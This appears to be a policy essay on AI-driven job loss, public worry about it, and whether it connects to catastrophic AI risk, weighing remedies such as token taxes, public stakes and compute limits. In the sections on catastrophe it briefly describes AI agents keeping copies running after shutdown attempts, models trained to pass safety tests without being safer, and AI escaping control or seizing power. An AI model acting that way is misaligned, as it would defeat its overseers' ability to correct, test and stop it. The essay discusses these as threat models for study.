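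The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI changes too quickly to measure what AI can do. It was 38,579 in May, when AI was the most common reason given for cuts, according to CME Group (2026). It fell to 1,265 by October, then rose to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can cause swings like these, and some describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, named AI among its reasons for wanting to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

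The main objection to the count of AI layoffs is that nobody checks the reasons companies give. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and another may keep quiet about AI to avoid alarming its staff. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never offer, which seem to matter more than layoffs so far. It could therefore exceed the number of layoffs AI caused and still fall short of the number of people AI has displaced.

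Greenberg, in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*, reports that King's College London surveyed 500 employers and found that 22% had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI. Among large organisations, the share was 29%. These shares are substantial, but they don't measure how many jobs were affected, because an employer that left one post unfilled counts as much as one that closed a department.

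### Why has capability grown so much faster than displacement?

AI has become much better at paid work in a short time. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

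The score rose sixteenfold, while the gap in the payroll data widened slowly. But the payroll data end in June 2026, five months before that model came out, so they mostly reflect how employers responded to much weaker systems.

An agent that succeeds on four projects in ten is also less useful to an employer than it sounds, because someone has to check all ten results and redo the six that failed. Both tasks shrink as the success rate rises, so later improvements could affect employment more than early ones. Freelance projects also come with a clear brief and end in a finished product, whereas much of an employee's work is finding out what needs doing.

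Low displacement up to mid-2026 is therefore poor evidence about what will happen in 2027 or 2028. People may have good reason to worry about AI and jobs even if AI has displaced few workers so far.

### What makes people worry?

People in more exposed occupations worry more about their jobs, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which analyses open-ended interviews with 80,508 Claude users. Anthropic measured exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. It used Claude to infer from what each person wrote what their occupation was and whether they thought AI was already replacing their role or soon would.

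For every 10 percentage points of exposure, the share of people who saw such a threat rose by 1.3 points, so two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would differ by only 6.5 points in worry. But few people raised the threat at all, and those in the most exposed quarter did so three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. People early in their careers also worried much more than senior workers, which matches the payroll evidence about who has lost out.

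Personal experience with AI also seems to affect how much people worry about job loss. Among people whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest gains worried most. A programmer who now finishes a day's work in an hour has good reason to wonder how many programmers her company needs. People whom AI had slowed down were also more worried than average. Some were artists and writers who found it useless for their own work but still expected it to flood their markets.

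The survey included only people who had a personal Claude account and chose to take part, and Anthropic counted only the worries they happened to mention. The link between worry and exposure could also arise because programmers read more about AI than primary school teachers do.

Few people can be worried because they have lost a job to AI themselves, but many may know someone who says they have. In an August 2026 survey, more than a quarter of young American adults said one or the other was true of them (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). A share that large doesn't require mass displacement. Suppose each young adult knows 50 people well enough to hear about their jobs, and 0.6% of people have lost a job to AI. The chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − 0.994^50, or 26%. A small number of layoffs can therefore make the threat feel personal to many people, as long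 as those who lost their jobs blame AI and talk about it.

Americans' fear about finding work has grown over several years. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) reports a Pew survey from around the start of October in which 48% of Americans were very concerned that people who want to work cannot find jobs. That was up from 27% in July 2022 and the highest since Pew began asking. In September, Americans put their chances of finding a new job within three months of being laid off at 46%, close to the lowest on record. Yet new claims for unemployment benefits had stayed below 200,000 a week for a month, which has rarely happened since the 1960s.

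So the fear fits slow hiring much better than layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. But Pew's question doesn't mention AI, and the largest jump between surveys, from 31% to 40%, came between January and September 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. Anything else that slowed hiring could have caused the same fear.

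News of AI layoffs does not explain the latest increase very well either. Concern rose from 44% in July to its October record, but Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts job cuts, described that period as "three quiet months" for cuts that employers blamed on AI. People may remember the headlines from May, or worry more about what they expect than about last month's news.

Executives' forecasts are an obvious source of such expectations. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the King's College London survey, 56% of the British public and 59% of employers agreed with him. Only 25% of the public agreed with a World Economic Forum forecast that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. These answers suggest that people find bad news about AI and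 jobs easier to believe than good news. They don't show that Amodei's prediction caused anyone's worry, because respondents may have first heard it from the pollster.

In the same survey, 32% of the public said AI was currently mainly replacing workers, and 24% said it was mainly assisting them. Among employers, 12% said replacing and 56% said assisting. Employers know more about their own staffing, but they also have a reason to describe it favorably. Most British workers (55%) were not worried about AI replacing their own job, which fits Tyler and Cook's argument about news coverage.

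### Telling which jobs AI took

People can rarely tell whether AI caused a particular layoff, just as they could not tell whether ozone loss caused a particular tumour. In both cases the harm is visible only in statistics. If ozone loss raised men's risk of squamous cell carcinoma by 21%, as in the earlier example, it would account for roughly one in six of their tumours (0.21 ÷ 1.21). In the payroll data, exposed occupations have about 21 fewer young workers for every 110 who might have worked there. Nobody can identify those missing workers or say how many of them would have had jobs without AI.

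The EPA could estimate how many more skin cancer cases each extra 1% of ultraviolet exposure would cause, but economists have no equivalent estimate for AI's effect on jobs. When a tool doubles what each worker can produce, a firm may halve its staff or keep them and sell twice as much, so the effect depends on demand as well as on the technology.

If AI displaces people mainly by reducing hiring, most of them will never be sure that it happened to them. A graduate may send a hundred applications without finding a job or learning whether the firms were using AI, saving money or choosing other candidates. Layoffs are easier to blame on someone, because a manager decided on them and usually gave a reason, even if it was not the real one.

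## Could the changes that cost people their jobs also lead to catastrophe?

They could, but the link is weaker than it was for ozone. More capable AI probably makes both job loss and catastrophe more likely, but either could happen without the other. Preventing the job losses would still leave much of the danger of catastrophe.

Ozone depletion sets a high standard for linking a personal threat to a wider one, because the same UV-B that caused skin cancer also harmed crops. But the cancer itself did not harm crops, so a perfect cure in 1987 would not have protected them.

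Some writers on AI make a claim like the one about ozone, that job loss and catastrophe share a cause. Others argue that job loss would itself help cause the catastrophe. One way to tell these claims apart is to imagine a law that makes every employer keep its staff and go on hiring as before, whatever AI can do. If the danger would remain under that law, job loss does not cause it.

### More capable AI as a common cause

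*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, compares AI capability to greenhouse gases. It attributes misinformation, job loss and the possibility of a machine takeover to increasingly capable AI, just as heat waves, droughts and rising seas all result from greenhouse gases.

The argument that the same changes could cause both job loss and catastrophe is most convincing for general skills. An AI agent that can plan a month of work, write reliable software and correct its own mistakes could replace a team of programmers. The same skills would help it break into a power company's network, or keep copies of itself running after its developer tried to shut it down. Developers can train a model to refuse such tasks, but it still has the ability to do them.

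Still, the AI skills that could replace workers only partly overlap with those that could kill people. A model with deep knowledge of viruses, for example, could be very dangerous but displace few workers, because there are few virologists.

The post also notes an exception to its comparison. Most harms from AI grow gradually, but AI might escape human control only beyond some unknown threshold. This exception matters less than it seems, because the risk can still rise steadily even though the event itself would be sudden. If capability runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, each extra point adds one percentage point to the chance of having crossed it. But people would experience the two harms very differently. Job losses would mount for years, while loss of control would do no harm until the day it happened, and people couldn't tell from unemployment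 how close the threshold was.

The imaginary law would not remove this danger, because the models would be just as capable even if nobody lost a job. Ozone depletion was similar, in that curing the cancers it caused would not have prevented the damage to crops.

### When AI does AI research

Job loss and catastrophe are most closely linked in AI research, because the work that AI takes over there makes later AI more capable. The main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about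 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

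Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour a doubling would take. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI becomes more capable through larger training runs and through better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes labour and also computing power for experiments. In her simplest model these matter equally:

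rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

AI is doing an enormous amount of work here, but little of it seems to displace people. Cotra assumes that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. She also doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much, so most of the jobs that AI is in a sense doing would never have existed. The imaginary law would so change very little at Anthropic. The main effect on employment would come later and elsewhere, if faster research soon produced models that could replace accountants or lawyers, and faster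 research could also bring dangerous models sooner.

Faster research is not itself a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thought those models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. The larger worry is that the speed-up will feed on itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He thinks AI could be fully able to improve itself in less than a year if the trend continues, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

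### Do governments look after people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that replacing human workers could lead to catastrophe even if no AI ever rebelled. They say governments and companies serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. Governments tax wages, recruit soldiers from the population and depend on officials who can refuse an order. Companies need staff, and they need customers with wages to spend.

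If AI did most of the work people do now, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted. People would also find it harder to pressure them, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers. This loss of influence could eventually become permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme version. In the milder one, people stay rich through state benefits or shares in companies, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the extreme one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Even the milder version could be a catastrophe in the sense that humans permanently lose control, though many people living through it might feel comfortable.

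Workers may also get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, workers' pay could rise while their long-term position gets worse. This would be a serious problem for anyone counting on workers to feel threatened early.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. Governments that live off oil or minerals often neglect their citizens, because they don't need a healthy, educated population to tax. Drago and Laine expect the same from governments that live off AI. In their account, companies first stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay off increasingly senior staff. The state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, and spending on schools no longer brings it any return.

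Oil states provide some evidence for this, but they differ widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway also earns a lot from oil, and its people are among the best off in the world.

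Drago and Laine think Norway did well because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and that rulers like Oman's shared their wealth partly because they feared revolt. They expect AI-powered surveillance and cheap drones to make governments much less afraid of revolt. This is plausible, but they still accept that governments can have reasons to look after people whose work they don't need. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote.

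Pensioners do have the advantage of living among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has had to look after a whole population whose work nobody needed, so the examples of pensioners and Norway can't settle the question.

The imaginary law would not help much here either. Suppose it required a bank to keep paying ten thousand clerks after AI had taken over their work. The clerks would still have an income, but the government would depend on the profits from the AI, and a strike by the clerks would have no effect. The danger comes from people no longer being needed, while most people who fear losing their job presumably think first of the pay.

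*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) focuses more on lost income. Its diagram of gradual loss of control runs from capable AI to displaced workers to people who cannot afford to live, so meeting people's needs would be a large part of the solution. Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution would shift the problem to the state, which would gain economic power over everyone it supported. They seem right that receiving an income from the government gives people less influence than doing work the government needs, but people with a vote and enough to eat are still much safer than people with neither.

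Some jobs also matter far more than others. Soldiers and police officers are a small part of the workforce, so a government could replace them with obedient machines while unemployment was low. It would then no longer have to worry that its forces might refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop what was happening even if they noticed it. Companies would use the money they made from AI to influence politicians and public opinion, and countries that held back would fall behind their rivals.

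Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds Kulveit and colleagues' account too mechanical. He says they consider only the feedback that makes things worse and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. He expects the European Union's stronger protections for workers to soften the shock there, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how companies use AI.

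If Jedlička is right, job loss might make gradual disempowerment less likely, because it would give people a reason to resist. But he accepts that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Workers can also resist most effectively while employers still need them, which may be before most of them feel threatened. And tight control by the Chinese Communist Party could slow the spread of AI without giving ordinary people any more influence.

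Jedlička does not expect the resistance to be peaceful. He imagines a bloc of people whose living depends on AI in conflict with people who have lost work or independence because of it. Such a conflict would make a quiet, gradual loss of power less likely, but it could cause dangerous instability.

### Job loss as a strain on institutions

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI could cause several harms at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that each could contribute to a catastrophe by leaving society less able to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality, for example, could produce a large group of ambitious people with no hope of joining the elite. They might try to overthrow that elite, with support from a public that felt cheated. A government fighting off coups would be worse at stopping someone from using AI to make a biological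 weapon.

Bales describes three ways these changes could end in permanent disaster. A few people or countries could seize nearly all power, societies could hand over their most important decisions to competing AI systems, or AI could take control by force. He thinks a forcible takeover would be easier in a society already in crisis.

Job loss could make other dangers worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance over the next decade that terrorists release a virus designed with AI. A stable government would fail to contain it 5% of the time, and a government in turmoil 20% of the time. The chance of disaster is then 0.5% with a stable government and 2% with one in turmoil. If mass unemployment caused the turmoil, a law that prevented the unemployment would remove three-quarters of the risk, while preventing the attack would remove all of it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how job loss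 could greatly increase the risk of a disaster it couldn't cause by itself.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario with a similar structure. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and plans for a universal basic income have fallen short. Manipulation, surveillance and security threats have also weakened society. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Job loss doesn't cause the blackout in this scenario, though it may make the riots worse.

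The hardest part to believe is that a terrible crisis would become an unrecoverable one. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic demonstrated. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why nobody could recover from it. Bales accepts that any argument about such a severe catastrophe is speculative, and claims only that the possibility deserves attention. He adds that AI could create enough new work to offset the job losses, although unemployment might rise for a while first.

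One harm can sometimes reduce another, too. Bales suggests that dramatic accidents might lead governments to regulate AI more carefully. Job losses could have the same effect if governments responded to workers' anger by regulating AI before that anger turned into unrest.

### Job loss without catastrophe, and catastrophe without job loss

The table gives an invented example of each combination of displacement and catastrophe.

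| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Little displacement** | AI helps radiologists read scans, and hospitals employ as many of them as before. | A small group uses AI to design a virus that kills hundreds of millions of people, at a time when most offices still have their usual staff. |
| **Mass displacement** | Obedient AI does almost all paid work. An elected government taxes its owners and pays everyone a good income, and voters can still remove that government. | A government funded by AI companies and guarded by drones cancels elections. Its citizens have no work to withhold in protest. |

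The cases in the top-right and bottom-left cells are both easy to imagine for AI. For ozone, the equivalent cells were almost empty, because UV-B strong enough to cause many more skin cancers would very likely have damaged crops too.

Safe AI could still cause mass job loss. An employer is more likely to let an AI do its accounts if the AI never lies or exceeds its instructions, so research that made AI more trustworthy could reduce the risk of catastrophe while putting more people out of work. Kulveit and colleagues would doubt that such a world could stay safe, because society could drift away from what people want even if every AI did as it was told. Whether they are right depends mainly on whether voting can still protect people who have lost their economic leverage.

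Narrow automation, such as translation software and warehouse robots, can put people out of work without bringing anyone closer to making a pathogen or building a system that nobody can control. A rise in job losses is therefore weak evidence of a growing risk of catastrophe unless general-purpose AI is causing it.

Catastrophe could also come before mass job loss. Mass displacement requires thousands of employers to reorganise their work, which takes years, whereas a terrorist needs access to only one capable model. A developer could also lose control of a model before selling it to anybody. Sterri and Skjelbred expect job losses to come first because investors want products they can sell, but commercial pressure does not guarantee that order. METR found that research at Anthropic was speeding up while economists had still found no widespread displacement.

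Mass job loss and catastrophe may still be connected, because mass job loss would probably require very capable AI, which would probably also be more dangerous. Catastrophe is therefore more likely in a future where most people have lost their jobs than in one where AI stopped improving today. But low unemployment would be weak evidence that AI is safe, because the most capable models could be dangerous well before most employers had learned to use them.

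## Would the remedies for job loss also make catastrophe less likely?

Most remedies for job loss would not make catastrophe less likely. Retraining, wage insurance and basic income help people after AI has taken their work, but they don't make the AI less dangerous. Taxes and public ownership could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on their design. Only slowing AI development, or limiting the computing power it needs, would clearly reduce both job loss and the risk of catastrophe, and governments would find those measures the hardest to impose. The ozone problem was different, because phasing out CFCs protected both skin and crops.

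A remedy for job loss can affect the risk of catastrophe by changing how fast companies build dangerous systems, how well anyone tests them, how much governments know about them, or who profits from faster development.

### Help after the job has gone

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites American evidence that wage insurance gets more people back into work. It may pay for itself, because the government saves on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government retraining as mixed, but short courses linked to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly.

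Remedies such as income support don't affect how companies build or test AI, so they would affect catastrophic risk only indirectly and could raise or lower it. Secure incomes might prevent the unrest that Bales thinks would weaken governments, but Sterri and Skjelbred worry that comfortable workers would not demand a ban on advanced AI.

Basic income works in much the same way if ordinary taxes pay for it. If the money comes from AI companies, people may start to depend on those companies doing well. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), Dario Amodei has suggested both kinds of funding, either taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

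### Would a tax on AI use slow down training?

A government could tax the AI that employers use, so that replacing people saved less money. AI companies usually bill by the token, a short piece of text. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the bill. A fixed charge per token would not work for long. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that token prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, tokens that cost $1 today would cost half a cent next year, and a fixed charge of 10 cents on them would go from a tenth of their price to twenty times their price.

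In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) object that a token tax does not apply to training, because a company sells no tokens while it trains a model. The tax can slow training only by reducing what the company expects to earn afterwards.

Suppose a company is choosing between two training runs. The smaller costs $10 billion, and its model will bring in $30 billion in sales and cost $10 billion to run. The larger costs $20 billion, and its model will bring in $48 billion and cost $16 billion to run. Without a tax, the larger run makes $12 billion in profit and the smaller makes $10 billion, so the company chooses the larger one.

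The government then taxes AI use at work. The tax raises what customers pay, so they buy less. The company's price before tax stays the same, so its sales and running costs fall by the same percentage. The table gives the company's profit in each case.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Tax on use, sales fall 15% | $7.0 billion | $7.2 billion |
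| Tax on use, sales fall 20% | $6.0 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 15% tax on computing power | $7.0 billion | $6.6 billion |

If sales fall by 15%, employers use less AI but the company still trains the larger model. It switches to the smaller one only if sales fall by more than a sixth. If half its customers were consumers or foreigners who did not pay the tax, sales to the other half would have to fall by more than a third before it switched. Even then, a company racing to be first might train the larger model.

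The last row assumes that the company spends money only on computing power and does not raise its prices. A 15% tax on computing power takes $3 billion from the profit on the smaller run, the same as the tax on use did when sales fell by 15%. But the tax on computing power also makes training more expensive, so the company now prefers the smaller run.

A tax on use would also miss some of the most worrying uses of AI. When a company's own models help its researchers build the next model, nobody buys any tokens, so there is no sale to tax. If the tax leads customers to buy less, the company may have spare chips for research, so the tax could speed up development in the short run.

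The AI tax that some economists prefer would do still less to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would tax AI services sold to consumers but exempt those that businesses use in production. Irwin and colleagues agree that a chatbot sold by one business to another should be exempt, so a firm that replaced its call centre with one would pay no tax on it. These proposals are meant to raise money as revenue from wage taxes shrinks, without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on computing power because they would discourage data centres. Someone worried about catastrophe might want such a tax for the same reason. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, though the company had no say in the analysis.

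A tax on use could still help by paying for oversight. In the example with a 15% fall in sales, a 10% tax would raise about $4 billion from the larger model. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models, was due to receive up to $10 million in 2026. Adding 0.25% of the tax revenue would double that amount. But Congress would have to reserve the money for testing, and might prefer to spend it on displaced workers.

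Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests. This would give developers a reason to take testing seriously, but also to train models that pass the tests without being any safer.

Collecting the tax could also give governments useful information. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that rent out computing power to check how many tokens AI developers sell. These companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether it is used to train models or run them. Irwin and colleagues also suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, to catch firms that avoid the tax by running models on their own machines. Governments could also use such a register to see who might be able to train a dangerous model, which could do more to prevent catastrophe than the tax itself.

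### Would a share of the profits make people want faster AI?

Several proposals would give the public a share of AI companies. OpenAI has offered the US government a 5% stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Anthropic wants Americans to have investment accounts that could include shares in AI companies. A Senate bill would go much further, taking half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

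The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan shares Sanders's worries about AI but thinks the fund would be a mistake. He argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that people who received these payments would begin to think like investors. AI companies become more profitable as they automate more jobs and build more capable systems, so the public would have a financial reason to stop worrying about either.

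Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more concerned about the government's incentives. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they say a government with a large stake would want to remove regulations and encourage people to use AI, whether or not it was safe. They think Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its action on climate change. Tech Policy Press' *Is the age of purely private-sector AI coming to an end?* adds that a government might investigate a company it partly owned less aggressively.

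The effect on individuals would probably be small at first. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 30%, a payment of $1,000 a year would fall by $300, or about $6 a week. Many people would accept that for protection against a catastrophe. But if AI had taken most jobs and the payment had grown to $30,000, the same rule would cost each person $9,000 a year, perhaps from their only income. People would therefore lose the most money from slowing AI down when it was most capable.

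The government would feel the loss much sooner. A 30% fall would cut a $7 trillion fund by $2.1 trillion, possibly on the day the rule was announced, because share prices depend on future profits. Nolan, Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer taxes, but a government that relied on AI taxes would also have a reason to want AI companies to grow. That incentive would be weaker if the tax fell on current sales, because a rule against training more dangerous models would not immediately reduce sales.

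Supporters of public ownership can reply that shares come with votes. Under the Senate bill, a commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions, and Bernie Sanders says Americans must be able to "slow it down". This could be an effective check, especially if the commission could stop a training run that regulators had no power to ban. But the president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them, so they might well come under pressure to keep the payments rising.

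The bill could also slow AI by frightening investors. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* opposes the bill as a threat to American leadership in technology. If R Street is right about the damage, American companies would build dangerous systems more slowly, though foreign rivals might not slow down.

Another reply is that sharing the profits would provide time and build trust. Anthropic says its framework is meant to "buy time" for workers, firms and governments to adapt. People who expect to benefit from AI may trust the government more and be less likely to turn to violence. But the extra time would help prevent a catastrophe only if somebody used it to make AI safer, and monthly payments do not make developers wait. Trust could also lead people to stop asking for safety rules. Payments tied to AI profits seem more likely to increase the risk than reduce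 it, unless the public's votes came with clear instructions to put safety first.

### Layoff reports and bargaining rights

Governments could require employers to report layoffs caused by AI. This would improve on the voluntary explanations companies give now, but it would reveal little about dangerous systems. AI has sped up research at Anthropic without seeming to displace many of its staff, so a layoff report from the company would probably have been blank.

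Anthropic supports requiring AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and how it affects their workers. If AI companies also had to report how much of their own research AI was doing, governments could use the same reports to watch for both job losses and models that were helping to build their successors.

Workers could also gain the right to refuse an AI system or bargain over how their employer uses it. A hospital's nurses might insist on a trial before an AI system sets drug doses, and report its mistakes afterwards. Workers at a power company might refuse to let an AI control the grid unless a person could switch it off. This would make some dangerous uses less likely. In most workplaces, though, bargaining would affect only the staff and their employer, and a union might reasonably accept higher pay or a redundancy package instead of better testing.

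The employees who could do most about catastrophic risk work at the AI companies. If labour law protected them from being fired for refusing to release a model that had failed its safety tests, it would also serve as a safety rule. But they may own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

### Limits on data centres and slower development

Developers use data centres both to train models and to run them for customers. A limit on data centres, or a tax on their electricity, could therefore slow both job loss and the development of dangerous systems. Virginia has approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in America, according to Faivre and Cen.

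The main weakness of limiting data centres in one state is that a developer can train the same model in another state or country. Security might be worse there, which would make the finished model easier to steal. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a projection of nearly $600 billion in AI investment in the United States in 2026, so companies have a strong reason to build elsewhere. A limit that covered many countries would be more effective, but a company short of computing power might still reserve what it has for research and sell less to customers. That would protect jobs more than it reduced the danger.

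Slowing AI development directly would be the remedy most like phasing out CFCs. If companies took four years to make the progress they would otherwise make in two, workers would have more time to adapt and researchers would have more time to learn how to control the models. But people would also wait longer for better medicines and other benefits, and if only the more careful companies slowed down, the others could take the lead.

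Slower *adoption* might not make catastrophe less likely. At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support rules and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because any that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. But developers could keep improving their models while employers waited. The gap between the most capable systems and those the public had seen would then widen, and people might underestimate how dangerous the most capable ones were.

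### What would measures against catastrophe do for jobs?

The main proposals for preventing catastrophe rarely mention employment. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety procedures before companies released the most advanced models, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. Anthropic published its economic framework alongside a separate one for advanced AI, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as including independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic would not have needed the second framework if the economic measures were enough to prevent catastrophe.

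Testing whether a model can design a virus does not protect an accountant's job, unless it delays the model's release. Incident reporting helps developers and governments learn from accidents and near misses, and security rules make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a model. Neither gives employers much reason to keep their staff, and more reliable AI could replace more workers.

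Liability, the duty to pay for harm, might help a little with both problems. If an employer has to pay for its AI's mistakes, a careful human employee becomes better value. Developers would also have a reason to avoid disasters, but not a strong enough one. Suppose a company worth $500 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion.

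Limits on computing power would do more to reduce both harms. A government could cap how much a company uses to train one model, which would delay both the most dangerous systems and the ones most able to replace people. Employers could still use existing models, so some displacement would continue. Faivre and Cen warn that companies can reorganise their work to stay just below a threshold. Better methods would also let companies do more with the same computing power.

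The table rates each measure in the form a government seems most likely to adopt. "Helps" in the second column means the measure prevents job losses or makes them easier to bear.

| Measure | Job loss | Catastrophic risk | Reason for the rating on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and wage insurance | Helps | Neutral | Developers build and test the same models. |
| Basic income from general taxes | Helps | Neutral | It might prevent unrest, but does not slow development. |
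| Tax on AI use at work | Helps | Neutral | Training continues unless expected revenue falls a lot. |
| Public stakes in AI companies | Helps | May hurt | The government and public gain from faster development. |
| Layoff reporting | Neutral | Neutral | Dangerous models can exist without layoffs. |
| Rights to refuse or bargain | Helps | Neutral | They matter in only a few critical workplaces. |
| Limits on data centres | Helps | Helps | Less computing power is available, unless companies build elsewhere. |
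| Slower development | Helps | Helps | There is more time for safety work, if all the leading developers slow down. |
| Testing before release | Neutral | Helps | Developers can find dangerous abilities before the public has access. |
| Incident reporting | Neutral | Helps | Governments learn about failures sooner. |
| Liability | Helps | Helps | Carelessness costs more, though no company could pay for the worst disasters. |
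| Security rules | Neutral | Helps | Dangerous models are harder to steal. |
| Limits on computing power | Helps | Helps | Companies cannot train the largest models as soon. |

A government could also combine measures, for example by taxing the computing power that companies use to train models and spending some of the money on retraining workers and some on testing models. Workers would then have a reason to support a tax that also made dangerous models more expensive to build.

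### What does the British public ask for?

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) surveyed the British public and employers about policy as well as job losses. It gave them pairs of opposing statements and asked which was closer to their view.

| Statement | Public: agree | Public: prefer the opposite | Employers: agree | Employers: prefer the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if this slows development | 66% | 13% | 66% | 29% |
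| Protect jobs and working conditions, even if firms adopt AI more slowly | 53% | 22% | 48% | 47% |
| Guarantee retraining and support for displaced workers | 53% | 27% | 51% | 43% |
| Tax companies that replace workers with AI, to fund retraining | 53% | 21% | 49% | 43% |

The remaining respondents said they did not know. They made up about a quarter of the public on both the tax and protecting jobs, so opinion on both could still change a lot.

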